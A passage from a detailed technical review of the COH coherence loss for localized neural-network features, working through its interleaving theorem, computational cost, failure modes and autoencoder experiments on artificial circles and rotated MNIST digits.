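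Raw distances between rows and between columns are hard to compare, because a column may have thousands of entries and a row only a few hundred. Gaukstad and colleagues therefore divide the distances between samples by their mean, and the distances between features by theirs. The average distance in each cloud is then 1, and the values of ε below are in these units unless stated otherwise.

A feature's variance is closest to the idea of a localized receptive field. Covering is less intuitive, but it detects a problem that variance misses. Suppose a feature responds to two samples with strength 4 and to a third with strength 1, and no other feature responds to any of them. The third sample has a weight of only 1/33 in the feature's average, so the typical sample has an activation of 3.9 and the feature's variance is just 0.26 in raw units. But this feature is the only description of the third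 sample, and it is a poor one because the sample's activation of 1 is far from 3.9, which gives it a covering value of 8.5.

The smallest possible value, ε = 0, requires that all features active for the same sample be identical and that all samples activating the same feature be identical. The matrix then splits into separate blocks, each with a single activation strength. That would suit data in distinct clusters. A circle needs overlapping features that differ from their neighbours, so its features cannot be perfectly coherent. Gaukstad and colleagues derive two example matrices from a circle. The one with matching loops has ε = 0.18, and the other has ε = 1.46.

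### The six inputs again

The two designs for six inputs on a circle are small enough to work out by hand. In design A, each feature responds to two neighbouring inputs, while in design B, each feature responds to two inputs with one other input between them.

Feature 1 of design A responds to inputs 1 and 2, whose rows are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Both activations are 1, so the weights are each ½ and the typical sample is (1, ½, 0, 0, 0, ½). Each row differs from the typical sample by ½ in two places, which gives a squared distance of ½, so the variance of feature 1 before scaling is also ½.

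The relevant features for the covering of input 1 are features 1 and 6. The typical sample of feature 6 is (½, 0, 0, 0, ½, 1), which also differs from the row of input 1 by ½ in two places, so the covering value is again 0.5. By symmetry, every other variance and covering value in the matrix is also 0.5.

We scale these numbers by dividing them by the square of the mean distance between rows. Two rows are √2 apart if they share a feature and 2 apart if they don't. Six of the fifteen pairs share a feature, so the mean distance is about 1.77 and its square is about 3.12. Dividing 0.5 by 3.12 gives ε ≈ 0.16.

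Each step gives the same result in design B. Its feature 1 responds to inputs 1 and 3, whose rows, (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), are also √2 apart. Six of the fifteen pairs of rows again share a feature. Design B is therefore exactly as coherent as design A, although none of its features is contiguous.

The two designs tie because coherence is a property of the matrix alone, and the matrix does not record which inputs are neighbours on the circle. If the 7 turned by 60 degrees and the 7 turned by 240 degrees exchange rows in design A, four of the six features respond to inputs that are not neighbours. But the matrix still contains the same rows in a different order, so ε is still 0.16 and the persistence diagrams still show one loop.

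### How the inputs come in

The rows in a trained network can't move around this freely, because the encoder is a continuous function. A small change in the input produces only a small change in the row, unless the encoder is very steep. Suppose we fill in all the angles between 0 and 120 degrees in design B. Features 1 and 5 are active at 0 degrees, features 2 and 6 at 60 degrees, and features 1 and 3 at 120 degrees. Feature 1 would have to drop to zero by 60 degrees and return to its full activation by 120 degrees. A continuous encoder can do that, but a smoother encoder is likely to be easier to learn.

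Reconstruction works in the other direction, by stopping different inputs from having nearly the same row. Suppose that the decoder maps any two rows a distance *d* apart to outputs at most *Ld* apart. The distance between two inputs with those rows is then at most *Ld* plus their two reconstruction errors. If *L* and the reconstruction errors are small, a feature whose samples lie close together in the representation must therefore respond to inputs that are also close together.

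Together, coherence and an autoencoder's ordinary training can therefore produce localized features, but coherence alone does not guarantee them. Gaukstad and colleagues write in their abstract that if the data lie on a circle, coherent features must divide it into contiguous arcs, but design B is a counterexample. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that coherence makes the samples and features mirror each other, whereas earlier topological losses try to preserve the shape of the input or impose a chosen shape. If an encoder merges two rings of inputs into one, as some of theirs did, the features can still mirror the merged ring.

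Continuity and reconstruction help less if the data come in separate groups. For example, a dataset might contain many nearly identical photographs of each of 100 unrelated objects, numbered 1 to 100 in arbitrary order. If feature *j* responds with strength 1 to objects *j* and *j* + 1, and feature 100 to objects 100 and 1, then every feature is polysemantic. One might respond to a teapot and a bicycle. Yet ε is only about 0.13, lower than the 0.14 that Gaukstad and colleagues report for a trained autoencoder.

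This happens because sharing a feature brings two objects closer together in the representation. The teapot and the bicycle are √2 apart, compared with 2 for most pairs, so the feature they share appears to respond to similar things. The encoder doesn't have to be steep, since photographs of different objects are already far apart. The decoder can identify each object from its unique pair of features. This arrangement is not the most coherent one, since giving each object its own feature would reduce ε to 0, but a bound of 0.14 does not exclude it.

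### Spread and gaps

Like the mean resultant length, the variance of a feature measures spread, so it can miss a gap in the receptive field even within the representation. Suppose a feature responds equally to two tight patches of samples a distance *s* apart, and to nothing else. Its variance is *s*²/4, so at ε = 0.14 the gap between the patches can be as much as 0.75, which is three quarters of the average distance between samples.

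Squared weights also make weaker responses easier to miss. If the second patch is as large as the first but activates the feature only 40 per cent as strongly, it gets 14 per cent of the weight. The variance is then just 0.12, even if the patches are a full average distance apart. The other three kinds of quantity may rule out some of these cases, but none tests for gaps.

### The interleaving theorem

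The main theorem concerns the two point clouds. Each has a Vietoris–Rips filtration, the growing series of complexes that joins points up to 2*t* apart at scale *t*. Gaukstad and colleagues prove the following:

**If *M* is ε-coherent and neither φ nor ψ increases any distance, the filtrations of the samples and the features are √ε-interleaved.**

A function that never increases distances is called 1-Lipschitz. More generally, a K-Lipschitz function multiplies distances by at most K.

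Two filtrations are δ-interleaved if each can be mapped into the other with the scale increased by δ. A simplex of samples at scale *t* maps to a simplex of features at scale *t* + δ, and the same holds from features to samples. Mapping to the other filtration and back must also be equivalent, up to continuous deformation, to staying in the original filtration and increasing the scale by 2δ.

The round trip lets us infer loops among the features from loops among the samples. For example, with δ = 0.3, a loop among the samples that appears at scale 0.1 and fills in at scale 1 maps to the features at scale 0.4 and back to the samples at scale 0.7, where it is still open. If the loop had been filled in among the features at scale 0.4, its image would also be filled in when it came back, so the features must have a loop too. With δ = 0.5, the loop would return at scale 1.1, where it is already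 filled in, so we couldn't conclude that the features have a loop.

Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, use the general result that a δ-interleaving limits how much two persistence diagrams can differ. *Induced Matchings and the Algebraic Stability of Persistence Barcodes* (2013) shows how to match the bars of the two barcodes so that the ends of matched bars differ by at most δ and any unmatched bar is at most 2δ long. These bounds hold for components, loops and cavities, so the method does not require choosing in advance which kind of hole to look for.

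### Why the theorem holds

φ(*r*ᵢ) is an average of features and usually not a column of the matrix, so Gaukstad and colleagues replace it in the proof with the nearest column, written Φ(*r*ᵢ). They define Ψ in the same way for features. Locality means that the average squared distance from φ(*r*ᵢ) to the sample's features is at most ε, so at least one of those features is within √ε. The replacement therefore moves the point by at most √ε.

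If two samples are at most 2*t* apart, so are their typical features, because φ does not increase distances. Snapping moves each typical feature by at most √ε, so the two real features are at most 2*t* + 2√ε apart. They are therefore joined at scale *t* + √ε, which is the required delay.

The round trip from samples to features and back relies on covering. Without snapping, it moves a sample by at most √ε, because the sample is within that distance, on average, of its features' typical samples. Each of the two snaps adds at most another √ε. The first snap happens among the features, but ψ doesn't increase distances, so the resulting error among the samples is no larger. The total error is therefore at most 3√ε, which is less than the 4√ε in distance that a delay of 2√ε in scale allows.

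The published proof applies ψ to a blend of features and assumes that ψ does not increase distances there either. A check on pairs of actual features would not test this. But the assumption can be limited to actual samples and features if the error from the first snap is allowed to be √2 times as large. The total error is then about 3.4√ε, which is still less than 4√ε, so the theorem still holds.

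### The assumption about distances

The definition of coherence does not prevent φ or ψ from stretching distances. Gaukstad and colleagues assume that neither map does, and they list as a limitation that they check this after training but do not enforce it. They tested 1,000 × 256 pairs at a time. In an experiment with two artificial circles, both maps satisfied the assumption. With rotated images of the digit 6, ψ stretched fewer than 0.002 per cent of pairs, but φ stretched 4.2 per cent, with a mean expansion of 1.045. With two digits, φ stretched 3.4 per cent of pairs, with a mean expansion of 1.054, while ψ stretched fewer than 0.2 per cent in nine of ten runs and 1.46 per cent in the other.

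These violations are small, but the theorem as stated allows none. Gaukstad and colleagues remark that it generalizes immediately, with a delay of K√ε for K-Lipschitz maps. That can't be right when K is greater than 1. Suppose one sample activates features 1 and 2 with strength 1 and another activates features 3 and 4 with strength 1. This matrix is perfectly coherent, so ε = 0 and the delay would be zero for any K, which means the two filtrations would have to match exactly. But after scaling, the samples are 1 apart and the two pairs of features are 1.5 apart, so the components merge at scale 0.5 among the samples and at 0.75 among the features.

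In a correct version, the maps may increase distances by up to η, and the same proof gives a delay of √ε + η/2. For two samples an average distance apart, an expansion of 1.045 adds 0.045 to the distance and about 0.02 to the delay. This is small compared with the single digit's approximate delay of √0.15, or 0.39. But η must bound the increase for every pair, and the reported expansion is a mean, so the exact delay in these experiments is unknown.

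A formula also gives an upper bound on K in advance, using the size of the largest column or row and the steepness of the weighting. This bound can be much too high. For the rows of the six-input designs, it allows distances to grow by a factor of 1.41, although the maps never increase them.

### How strong the guarantee is

At ε = 0.14 the delay is √0.14, or 0.37, so only bars longer than 0.75 are guaranteed to appear in both diagrams. The strength of this guarantee depends on how long the bars are when the average distance is 1.

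A round circle is a natural benchmark. Adamaszek and Adams (2015), in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle*, proved that its loop survives until the filtration joins points a third of the way round the circle. On a circle of radius *R*, those points are √3*R* apart in a straight line, so the loop ends at scale √3*R*/2. The mean distance between two points on the circle is 4*R*/π, which must equal 1, so *R* is 0.785. If the samples are dense, the loop begins near scale 0 and its bar is about 0.68 long.

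This is shorter than 0.75, so at ε = 0.14 the theorem does not guarantee that a round circle of samples has a matching loop among the features. The guarantee requires 2√ε to be below 0.68, or ε below about 0.116.

Samples with coherence this low cannot lie on a round circle. On such a circle, every feature would be a constant plus a cosine wave. Activations can't be negative, so the constant must be at least as large as the wave's amplitude, which makes the feature active almost all the way round. If the samples are evenly spread, the lowest possible ε is then about 0.34. Narrower features require the curve of samples to bend through more dimensions.

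A different curve has a different bar. Adamaszek, Adams and Reddy (2017), in *On Vietoris-Rips complexes of ellipses*, found when the loop ends for a slightly flattened ellipse with half-axes *a* and 1, where *a* is at most √2. Points must be joined up to a distance of

4√3*a* / (*a*² + 3)

which Adams, Carvajal and colleagues (2025), in *Vietoris-Rips complexes of ellipses at larger scales*, describe as the side of the smallest equilateral triangle with its corners on the ellipse. For *a* = √2 this is 1.96. With points spread evenly in the angle that parametrizes the ellipse, the scaled bar is 0.63 long, and the theorem guarantees the loop only for ε below 0.10.

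The ideal tiling that Sengupta and colleagues derived is a better test than either of these curves, since neither looks as a coherent representation should. In this tiling, each feature's response is a cosine wave cut off at zero. If inputs and preferred angles are both spread densely and evenly around the circle, the samples and features have exactly the same shape and the barycentric maps do not increase distances, so the theorem applies.

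| Width of each receptive field | ε | Bar length needed for the guarantee | Actual bar length in both diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 120° | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 60° | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

In every row of the table, the loop appears in both diagrams, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Narrower receptive fields lower ε, but they also shorten the bar. Two inputs that share no features are the same distance apart whether they are 70 or 180 degrees apart on the circle. With narrow fields, most pairs share no features, so the average distance approaches the maximum and the bar shrinks towards 0.5, while the required length shrinks only to about 0.66.

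The theorem is loose because it adds up the worst possible errors at every step. In a regular tiling, the errors from averaging are similar everywhere and largely leave the shape intact. Gaukstad and colleagues describe interleaved spaces as having the same large-scale shape and differing only at scales below δ. This is fair if δ is small compared with the shape, but a δ of 0.37 is more than half the scale at which a typical loop fills in. The theorem explains why lowering ε should help, but when their trained networks have matching loops, the evidence for the match comes from the persistence diagrams.

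The guarantee is stronger for well-separated clusters. If the samples form two tight clusters of equal size, half of all pairs are in the same cluster and close to 0 apart, so the clusters must be about 2 apart for the mean distance to be 1. They merge at scale 1, well above the 0.75 required at ε = 0.14, so the features must also form two clusters that stay separate over a long range of scales. With four equally distant clusters, the bars are only 0.67 long, which is below 0.75, so the guarantee again does not apply.

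## Training a network to be coherent

The interleaving theorem applies only to a matrix that is already coherent. To get one, Gaukstad and colleagues add the COH loss to a network's ordinary training. For each batch of inputs, COH computes the locality and covering quantities and penalizes the largest. The computation is short, but a network can lower the loss without improving its features, and unlike older topological losses, COH never refers to the inputs.

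### One batch, step by step

In their autoencoder experiments, Gaukstad and colleagues use batches of 1,024 inputs and 256 features, so the activation matrix has 1,024 rows and 256 columns. COH processes it as follows:

1. The softplus function turns the encoder's scores into positive activations.
2. A random sample of pairs gives estimates of the mean distance between rows and the mean distance between columns.
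3. Squaring the activations and dividing by the row or column total gives the weights.
4. Weighted averages give the typical feature for each sample and the typical sample for each feature.
5. Each row and each column gets a variance and a covering value, 2,560 numbers in all. COH divides each by the square of the relevant mean distance.
6. COH subtracts a threshold τ = 0.1 from each number and replaces negative results with zero.
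7. For each of the four kinds of quantity, COH averages the 15 largest results. The loss is the sum of the four averages.

The total loss for an autoencoder is then

loss = reconstruction error + λ × COH

where λ is 0.001 for images of digits and 0.00001 for artificial circles. For word embeddings, the error in predicting hidden words takes the place of the reconstruction error.

### The reasons for the settings

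The softplus function is ln(1 + e^(β*x*))/β, with β = 20. It is close to *x* for positive scores and close to zero for negative ones, much like ReLU. But ReLU is flat below zero, so a feature with negative scores on every input gets no training signal and may stay off permanently. Softplus still has a slope of 0.018 at a score of −0.2, so the feature can recover. Softplus also ensures that no row or column is all zeros, which would leave the weights undefined.

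The drawback of softplus is that every feature is always slightly active. Suppose one feature responds to an input with strength 1 and the other 255 have scores of −0.2, which softplus turns into activations of about 0.0009. Squaring the activations reduces the combined weight of those 255 features from 19 per cent to 0.02 per cent. A softmax could also concentrate the weight on the strongest responses, but someone would have to tune its temperature.

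Dividing by the mean distance makes rows and columns comparable. Without this rescaling, a network could also meet any threshold just by shrinking its activations. If the encoder halved all its activations, the weights would stay the same but every squared distance would fall to a quarter of its value, and the decoder could undo the change by doubling its own weights.

The threshold is there because only a matrix of separate blocks can reach ε = 0, so a loss that kept pushing ε towards zero would favour breaking a circle into clusters. A threshold of 0.1 weakens that pressure but doesn't remove it. The ideal tilings of a circle by fields 60 to 180 degrees wide have ε between 0.13 and 0.21, so COH still penalizes them slightly, the widest fields most.

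COH averages the worst 15 because the single worst row or column sets ε, and an average over all of them could hide a few bad features. If 10 of the 256 features had a variance of 1.1 and the rest were below the threshold, the average excess would be 0.04 over all the features but 0.67 over the worst 15. Gaukstad and colleagues also say this makes the loss robust to outliers. It is less sensitive to them than penalizing only the single worst case would be, but more sensitive than an average over everything.

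### What it costs

The computation takes O(*B*²*L* + *BL*²) operations per batch of *B* samples with *L* features, most of them for the weighted averages. Computing all *B* typical features takes *B*²*L* multiplications, because each is an average over *L* features, which are lists of *B* numbers. Computing all *L* typical samples takes *BL*², because each is an average over *B* samples, which are lists of *L* numbers.

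Computing the loss for 256 features takes little time, though not always relative to the rest of training. In the small BERT model, an epoch took 3.68 seconds with COH and 1.87 without. The time needed to compute the loss doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the network, so the relative slowdown should be smaller in a bigger model with an equally wide layer.

SAEs for language models are far wider. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a download page for SAEs trained on one of its Gemma 3 models, lists widths from about 16,000 features to a million. With batches of 1,024 samples, the two parts of the cost would be:

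| Features | *B*²*L* | *BL*² |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.27 billion | 0.07 billion |
| 16,384 | 17 billion | 275 billion |
| 262,144 | 275 billion | 70,000 billion |

The second part soon dominates, but it is avoidable. COH depends only on the lengths of the typical samples and their dot products with the rows, and both can be computed from the 1,024 × 1,024 table of dot products between rows. This takes a small multiple of *B*²*L* operations, so the computation grows linearly with the number of features instead of quadratically.

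Sparsity is a harder problem. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with about 262,000 features, of which some 30 to 60 are active for each token. In a batch of 1,024 tokens, at least three quarters of those features would never be active. A feature active on a single token would have a variance of zero, whatever else it responds to in the rest of the data. For the average feature to be active on 20 tokens, a batch would need about 117,000 tokens. Computation grows with the square of the batch size, so each batch would take about 13,000 times as much. COH in its present form therefore suits layers with hundreds of features, most of which are active often.

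### Pushing clusters apart

Gaukstad and colleagues found two ways the loss can fail in word embeddings, where each sample is a token. The first comes from the rescaling. A network can divide the tokens into two clusters, such as verbs and everything else, and push the clusters apart. This raises the mean distance, which lowers every rescaled variance even if the features inside each cluster are as scattered as before.

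Suppose the two clusters are equally large and tokens in the same cluster are 1 apart on average. Half of all pairs are then in different clusters. If the network moves those pairs from 1 apart to 3 apart, the mean distance over all pairs rises from 1 to 2, and every variance within a cluster falls to a quarter of what it was. A feature with a variance of 0.4 would then score 0.1, which is low enough to avoid the penalty.

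To fix this, Gaukstad and colleagues also apply the loss to small neighbourhoods. For each batch, they compute COH once on 1,024 tokens and all 256 features. They pick five of those tokens at random as anchors. For each anchor, they take the 128 nearest tokens and the 32 features most active on them, and compute COH on that 128 × 32 matrix. The distance to a far-off cluster does not affect the scale inside a neighbourhood, so pushing clusters apart no longer helps there. They phase in these local matrices as the embedding becomes more coherent.

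The five local computations together need only about 1 per cent as many multiplications as the global one, and their size does not depend on the total number of features. Using them alone to apply COH to a large SAE would be unreliable, though, because a neighbourhood can contain one patch of a feature's receptive field and leave out another, making the feature look perfectly localized. Only the global computation can detect the second patch, but it is also the only one whose scale the network can inflate.

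### Moving the samples to fit the features

The second problem is that training can also lower the loss by rearranging the tokens, because each entry of the matrix belongs to both a row and a column. The tokens in a language model already have a meaningful arrangement, with "mother" near "father", which the features are meant to follow.

Suppose the word "bank" activates one feature for money and another for rivers. These features respond to different words, so the variance of the row for "bank" is high. The simplest way to reduce the variance is to switch off one of the two features, which discards one of the word's meanings.

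Gaukstad and colleagues therefore give the variance and covering of rows a tenth of the weight they give those of columns. This reduces the pressure on "bank", but the column terms can still move the tokens. If a feature responds to two dissimilar words, its variance falls if it stops responding to one of them or if the two words move closer together. The main safeguard is the model's own task of predicting hidden words, which becomes harder when the embedding confuses different words.

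### Topological autoencoders

Before COH, researchers had used topology in training mainly to make a network's codes keep the shape of its inputs. Moor, Horn and colleagues (2019), in *Topological Autoencoders*, add a term to an autoencoder's loss that compares distances between inputs with distances between their codes, the rows of the activation matrix. They compare only the distances that determine when separate components merge in the Vietoris–Rips filtration. These are the links of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the points. For each batch, the term is

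½ Σ (input distance − code distance)² over the links of the inputs' tree

+ ½ Σ (input distance − code distance)² over the links of the codes' tree

Both sums are necessary. For example, three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, lie at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and the encoder places them at 0, 1 and −1. The inputs' tree links *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. These links have lengths 1 and 2 in both spaces, so the first sum is zero. But the codes' tree links *a* to *c*, which are 1 apart as codes and 3 apart as inputs. The second sum is therefore nonzero, because the encoder has placed *c* closer to *a* than to *b*.

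Moor and colleagues tested the method on ten high-dimensional spheres enclosed in a larger one. Their autoencoder kept the small spheres inside the large one when it reduced the data to two dimensions, while five other methods, including an ordinary autoencoder, did not. Moor and colleagues did not think that a loss of zero would guarantee matching persistence diagrams. In *Topological Autoencoders++*, Clémot, Digne and Tierny (2025) proved that a loss of zero does guarantee this for connected components, provided that no two distances are equal.

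There is no such guarantee for loops. If an encoder cuts a ring of points at its widest gap and lays it out as a straight line with all the other gaps unchanged, both trees have the same links with the same lengths. The loss is then zero even though the loop is gone. Moor and colleagues tried including the distances at which loops appear and fill in, but found that this only made training slower. Clémot and colleagues show that this extended loss can also be zero when the loops differ, using two arrangements of six points in which the loop fills in at a distance of 1.73 in one and 1.82 in the other. Their own method also compares distances within the triangles that fill each loop.

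A recent successor, *Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* (Cheret, Létourneau and colleagues, 2026), penalizes the average squared difference between input distances and code distances over all pairs in a batch, without using trees or persistence diagrams. The user can replace the input distances with others, such as distances measured along the manifold. If every distance matched to within some amount, the persistence diagrams of the inputs and codes would differ by at most that amount, but a small average error still allows a few large errors.

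Cheret and colleagues compared nine kinds of autoencoder on 15 data sets, using two-dimensional codes. Theirs had the best average rank over six measures, 3.5 against 4.6 for topological autoencoders, though it was partly bound to do well on the two measures based on distances. On the measure of how well loops survive, an ordinary autoencoder ranked 3.7 on average, ahead of manifold matching (4.7) and topological autoencoders (6.7). Similarly, *Persistence-based topological optimization* (2026) reports that an autoencoder without any topological penalty kept the shape of data with two loops fairly well. The survey attributes this to the smoothness of the encoder. A loss designed to preserve topology may therefore add little where ordinary training already preserves it.

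### What each approach can miss

Losses that compare the distances between inputs with the distances between their codes do not directly constrain individual features. Rotating all the codes together preserves every distance but changes what each feature responds to. For example, the two broad features 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ reproduce a circle's distances exactly, so the topological and manifold-matching losses are both zero. COH penalizes this representation, whose ε is at least about 0.34.

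COH has the opposite weakness, since it can't distinguish the contiguous design A for six inputs on a circle from the broken design B. If the inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, the topological loss is about 0.9 for design A and at least 2.7 for design B, because design B places neighbouring inputs further apart than inputs two steps apart. COH also allows an encoder to merge two well-separated rings of inputs. The topological loss would discourage this, because merging the rings would shorten the long link between them in the inputs' tree.

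A network could be trained with both losses, since one compares inputs with samples and the other compares samples with features. Using both requires meaningful distances between inputs, which are not always available. Pixel distances between two photographs may be a poor measure of how similar their content is, and the input to a word-embedding layer is only a position in a vocabulary list, so the inputs have no shape to preserve. COH needs only the activation matrix, so it can be applied there directly.

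## Evidence from autoencoders

To test whether COH produces contiguous features, Gaukstad and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial circles and images of rotated digits. They knew the shape of these data, so they could compare every feature with it. With a single rotated digit, COH tuned every feature to a limited range of angles, which neither ordinary training nor an L1 penalty did. With two digits, COH still made the activation matrix coherent in every run, but the arrangement of the digits varied between runs. Adding an L1 penalty to COH made the arrangement consistent but reconstruction somewhat worse.

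### The networks and the scores

The encoder and decoder each have five layers, with 256 features between them. Gaukstad and colleagues compared three versions of this network. The plain version minimizes only the reconstruction error, the second adds an L1 penalty, and the third adds COH. All three use softplus, so their features are never negative.

The main score is the mean resultant length, which measures how localized a feature is on a circle, from 0 to 1. Gaukstad and colleagues call a feature tuned if it scores above 0.5, which is a lenient cut-off. A feature that responds evenly to one unbroken arc passes if the arc is narrower than about 217 degrees. A feature that responds equally to just two angles passes if they are less than 120 degrees apart, so a tuned feature can have a gap in its receptive field.

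A 180-degree version of the score doubles every angle first, so opposite angles count as the same. A feature that responds equally to a 7 at 10 degrees and at 190 degrees scores 0 on the ordinary version and 1 on the 180-degree version. A narrow arc scores high on both, so only a low ordinary score with a high 180-degree score indicates two opposite patches.

Purity measures whether a feature keeps to one group of inputs, such as one circle or one digit. With two groups, it is

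purity = 2 × (share of the response in the feature's preferred group) − 1

A feature that divides its response equally between the groups scores 0, and one with three quarters of its response in one group scores 0.5, the cut-off for calling it pure. The last score, the active share, is the average percentage of features active for a sample. A feature counts as active if its activation is above 1 per cent of the maximum.

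### Two artificial circles

The first data set contained 20,000 points from two separate circles in a 512-dimensional space. Gaukstad and colleagues used half the points for training and half for analysis. They report one run of each version, with almost identical reconstruction errors.

| Version | Active share | Tuned features | Pure features | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.3% | 43.0% | 0% | 0.53 |
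| L1 | 28.8% | 52.0% | 1.2% | 4.62 |
| COH | 73.9% | 100% | 90.2% | 0.14 |

The L1 penalty cut the share of active features by about two thirds, but only three of the 256 features became pure. COH made 231 of them pure, with far more features active at once. In this run, at least, the number of active features had little to do with whether each one responded to only a single circle.

The COH features were less tidy than the last two percentages suggest. A feature that responded to only one of two equally large circles could be active on at most 50 per cent of the samples. The average feature was active on 73.9 per cent, so it must also have been active on about half of the other circle or more. These extra responses were weak, since purity averaged 0.85, which means that more than 90 per cent of the typical feature's response was on one circle. But with a cut-off of 1 per cent, most receptive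 fields were not a single connected region.

The samples formed similar shapes in all three versions, but the persistence diagrams and two-dimensional maps of the features indicate that the features formed two separate circles only with COH. Gaukstad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sphere and a torus, and their plots show similar results. They did not systematically tune the weights of the two penalties for the circles, so this experiment is more a demonstration than a fair comparison of the three versions.

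### One rotated digit

The second experiment used handwritten 6s from MNIST, rotated to 72 evenly spaced angles, with 250 images at each angle. Gaukstad and colleagues trained on 90 per cent of the images and analysed the rest. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Version | Reconstruction error | Active share | Mean resultant length | Tuned features | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.012 | 53.3% | 0.46 | 43.8% | 1.11 |
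| L1 | 0.010 | 19.5% | 0.58 | 63.3% | 3.67 |
| COH | 0.011 | 33.2% | 0.88 | 100% | 0.15 |

The COH features look much like the ideal tiling that Sengupta and colleagues derived for a ring. If each feature were a truncated cosine 120 degrees wide, about a third of the features would be active for each image, the mean resultant length would be 0.90 and ε would be 0.17. All three are close to the measured values. The agreement is indirect evidence that each receptive field is a single arc, which Gaukstad and colleagues did not test directly.

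All the COH features also passed the 180-degree test, with an average score of 0.63. Gaukstad and colleagues attribute this to wide fields, but widening an arc lowers this score. An even, unbroken arc 99 degrees wide has an ordinary score of 0.88 and a 180-degree score of 0.57, so fairly narrow single arcs can explain the result.

A better choice of weight would not have rescued the L1 penalty. Gaukstad and colleagues tried six weights for each method:

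| Weight | L1: active share | L1: tuned | COH: active share | COH: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 48% | 49% | 46% | 49% |
| 0.0001 | 36% | 66% | 51% | 69% |
| 0.0005 | 27% | 68% | 36% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 23% | 60% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 10% | 60% | 32% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 43% | 30% | 100% |

With L1, the share of tuned features never exceeded 68 per cent. At the largest L1 weight, only 7 per cent of features were active for each image, but the share of tuned features fell to 43 per cent, below the plain network's 58 per cent in the same sweep. With COH, every feature was tuned at the four largest weights, and reconstruction error changed little.

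Some of the untuned L1 features may be switched off rather than scattered. Softplus gives a switched-off feature a tiny, nearly equal activation on every image, so its mean resultant length is close to 0 and it counts as untuned. L1 penalties can switch off a large part of a network. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) trained autoencoders with 15 neurons on two-dimensional data, and an L1 penalty silenced all but four neurons. COH discourages switching features off, because a feature that responds equally to every image has a scaled variance of at least 0.5, well above the threshold of 0.1.

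How much this matters depends on whether "maximum activation" in the active share means each feature's own maximum or the maximum over the whole matrix. With a per-feature maximum, a switched-off feature counts as active on every image. At the largest L1 weight, no more than 7 per cent of features could then be off, and most untuned features would have to be broad or scattered. With a matrix-wide maximum, switched-off features count as inactive and could make up much of the untuned share. The tuned percentages would then understate how selective the remaining L1 features are.

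Gaukstad and colleagues also tested whether the COH features could be used to determine the angle of an image. They used an algorithm to give each feature a position on the longest-lived loop among the features, then gave each image the position of its most active feature. These positions agreed closely with the true angles, which the algorithm had not used. As a second check, they averaged the images that activated a feature, weighting each by the feature's response, and got a recognizable 6 at one orientation.

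The evidence that the shapes match comes from the persistence diagrams and the recovered angles. The interleaving theorem adds little, because its assumption about distances held only approximately for the digits. Even if the assumption had held exactly, the theorem would be too weak at ε = 0.15 to guarantee a matching loop.

### Two digits and two arrangements

For the third experiment, Gaukstad and colleagues chose the digits 3 and 7, which look different from each other and from themselves upside down. A feature could now be selective for the digit, the angle or both. The table shows averages over ten runs, with standard deviations where they matter most.

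| Version | Error | Active share | Tuned | Tuned, 180° version | Purity | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.009 | 54.8% | 19.6 ± 2.1% | 17.0% | 0.33 ± 0.03 | 0.64 |
| L1 | 0.008 | 28.0% | 35.3 ± 4.7% | 29.3% | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 1.08 |
| COH | 0.009 | 38.6% | 26.2 ± 26.7% | 88.4% | 0.61 ± 0.27 | 0.16 |
| COH with L1 | 0.014 | 17.8% | 99.0 ± 0.9% | 98.7% | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.15 |

COH reached almost the same ε in every run, but its purity and tuning varied greatly. The averages don't represent a typical run because they mix two kinds of solution. The 3s and 7s stayed on separate circles in some runs and merged onto one circle in others, where a feature responded to both digits at a given orientation. The persistence diagram of a separated run has one more long-lived component than that of a merged run.

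In a merged solution, the individual features lose the information about which digit an image shows, but the network as a whole probably keeps it, contrary to what Gaukstad and colleagues write. If the activations were the same for a 3 and a 7, the decoder would have to output a blend of the two, which should raise the reconstruction error noticeably. Yet the error was 0.009 in all ten runs, to within rounding. The activations must therefore still differ between digits, by amounts that are small compared with the distances around the circle.

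Even in the separated runs, a feature could be localized in the representation but split between two ranges of rotation angle. In the run that Gaukstad and colleagues examine in detail, features for the 7 responded to a single range of angles, but features for the 3 responded to two opposite ranges, because the 3s went round their circle twice in one full rotation of the digit. The 3s did the same in one of Kalinin's autoencoders.

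This doubling explains the one comparison in which L1 did better. By the ordinary score, 35.3 per cent of L1 features were tuned, against 26.2 per cent of COH features. Opposite responses cancel in that score, which explains the difference more directly than sparsity, the reason Gaukstad and colleagues give. When opposite angles count as the same, 88.4 per cent of COH features were tuned, against 29.3 per cent of L1 features.

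The weight of the COH loss also affects the arrangement. In a sweep, average purity fell from 0.88 at a weight of 0.001 to 0.10 at 0.005, where the circles merged. At the higher weight, the features had an ordinary tuning score of only 0.15 and a 180-degree score of 0.74, so they grouped opposite angles as well as different digits. The merged run that Gaukstad and colleagues show from the main experiment does not group opposite angles, so the same images have at least three coherent arrangements.

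Some differences between runs are harmless. In a network that tiles a circle, for example, all the receptive fields can shift around the circle together without making reconstruction harder. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small autoencoders on rotated copies of one handwritten character and compared the runs that ended with 15 active features. The position of the receptive fields had a correlation of 0.76 with the similarity between the codes of two images 25 degrees apart, but only 0.03 with reconstruction error. Merging is more serious because it changes which kinds of input share a feature, and therefore what a person would conclude from looking at that feature.

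### COH combined with L1

Gaukstad and colleagues added an L1 penalty to COH to get the same arrangement every time. The two digits then formed separate circles in all ten runs, and nearly all the features were tuned to a single range of angles. On average, 91.9 per cent of the features were pure, compared with 44.5 per cent for COH alone, and ε stayed at 0.15.

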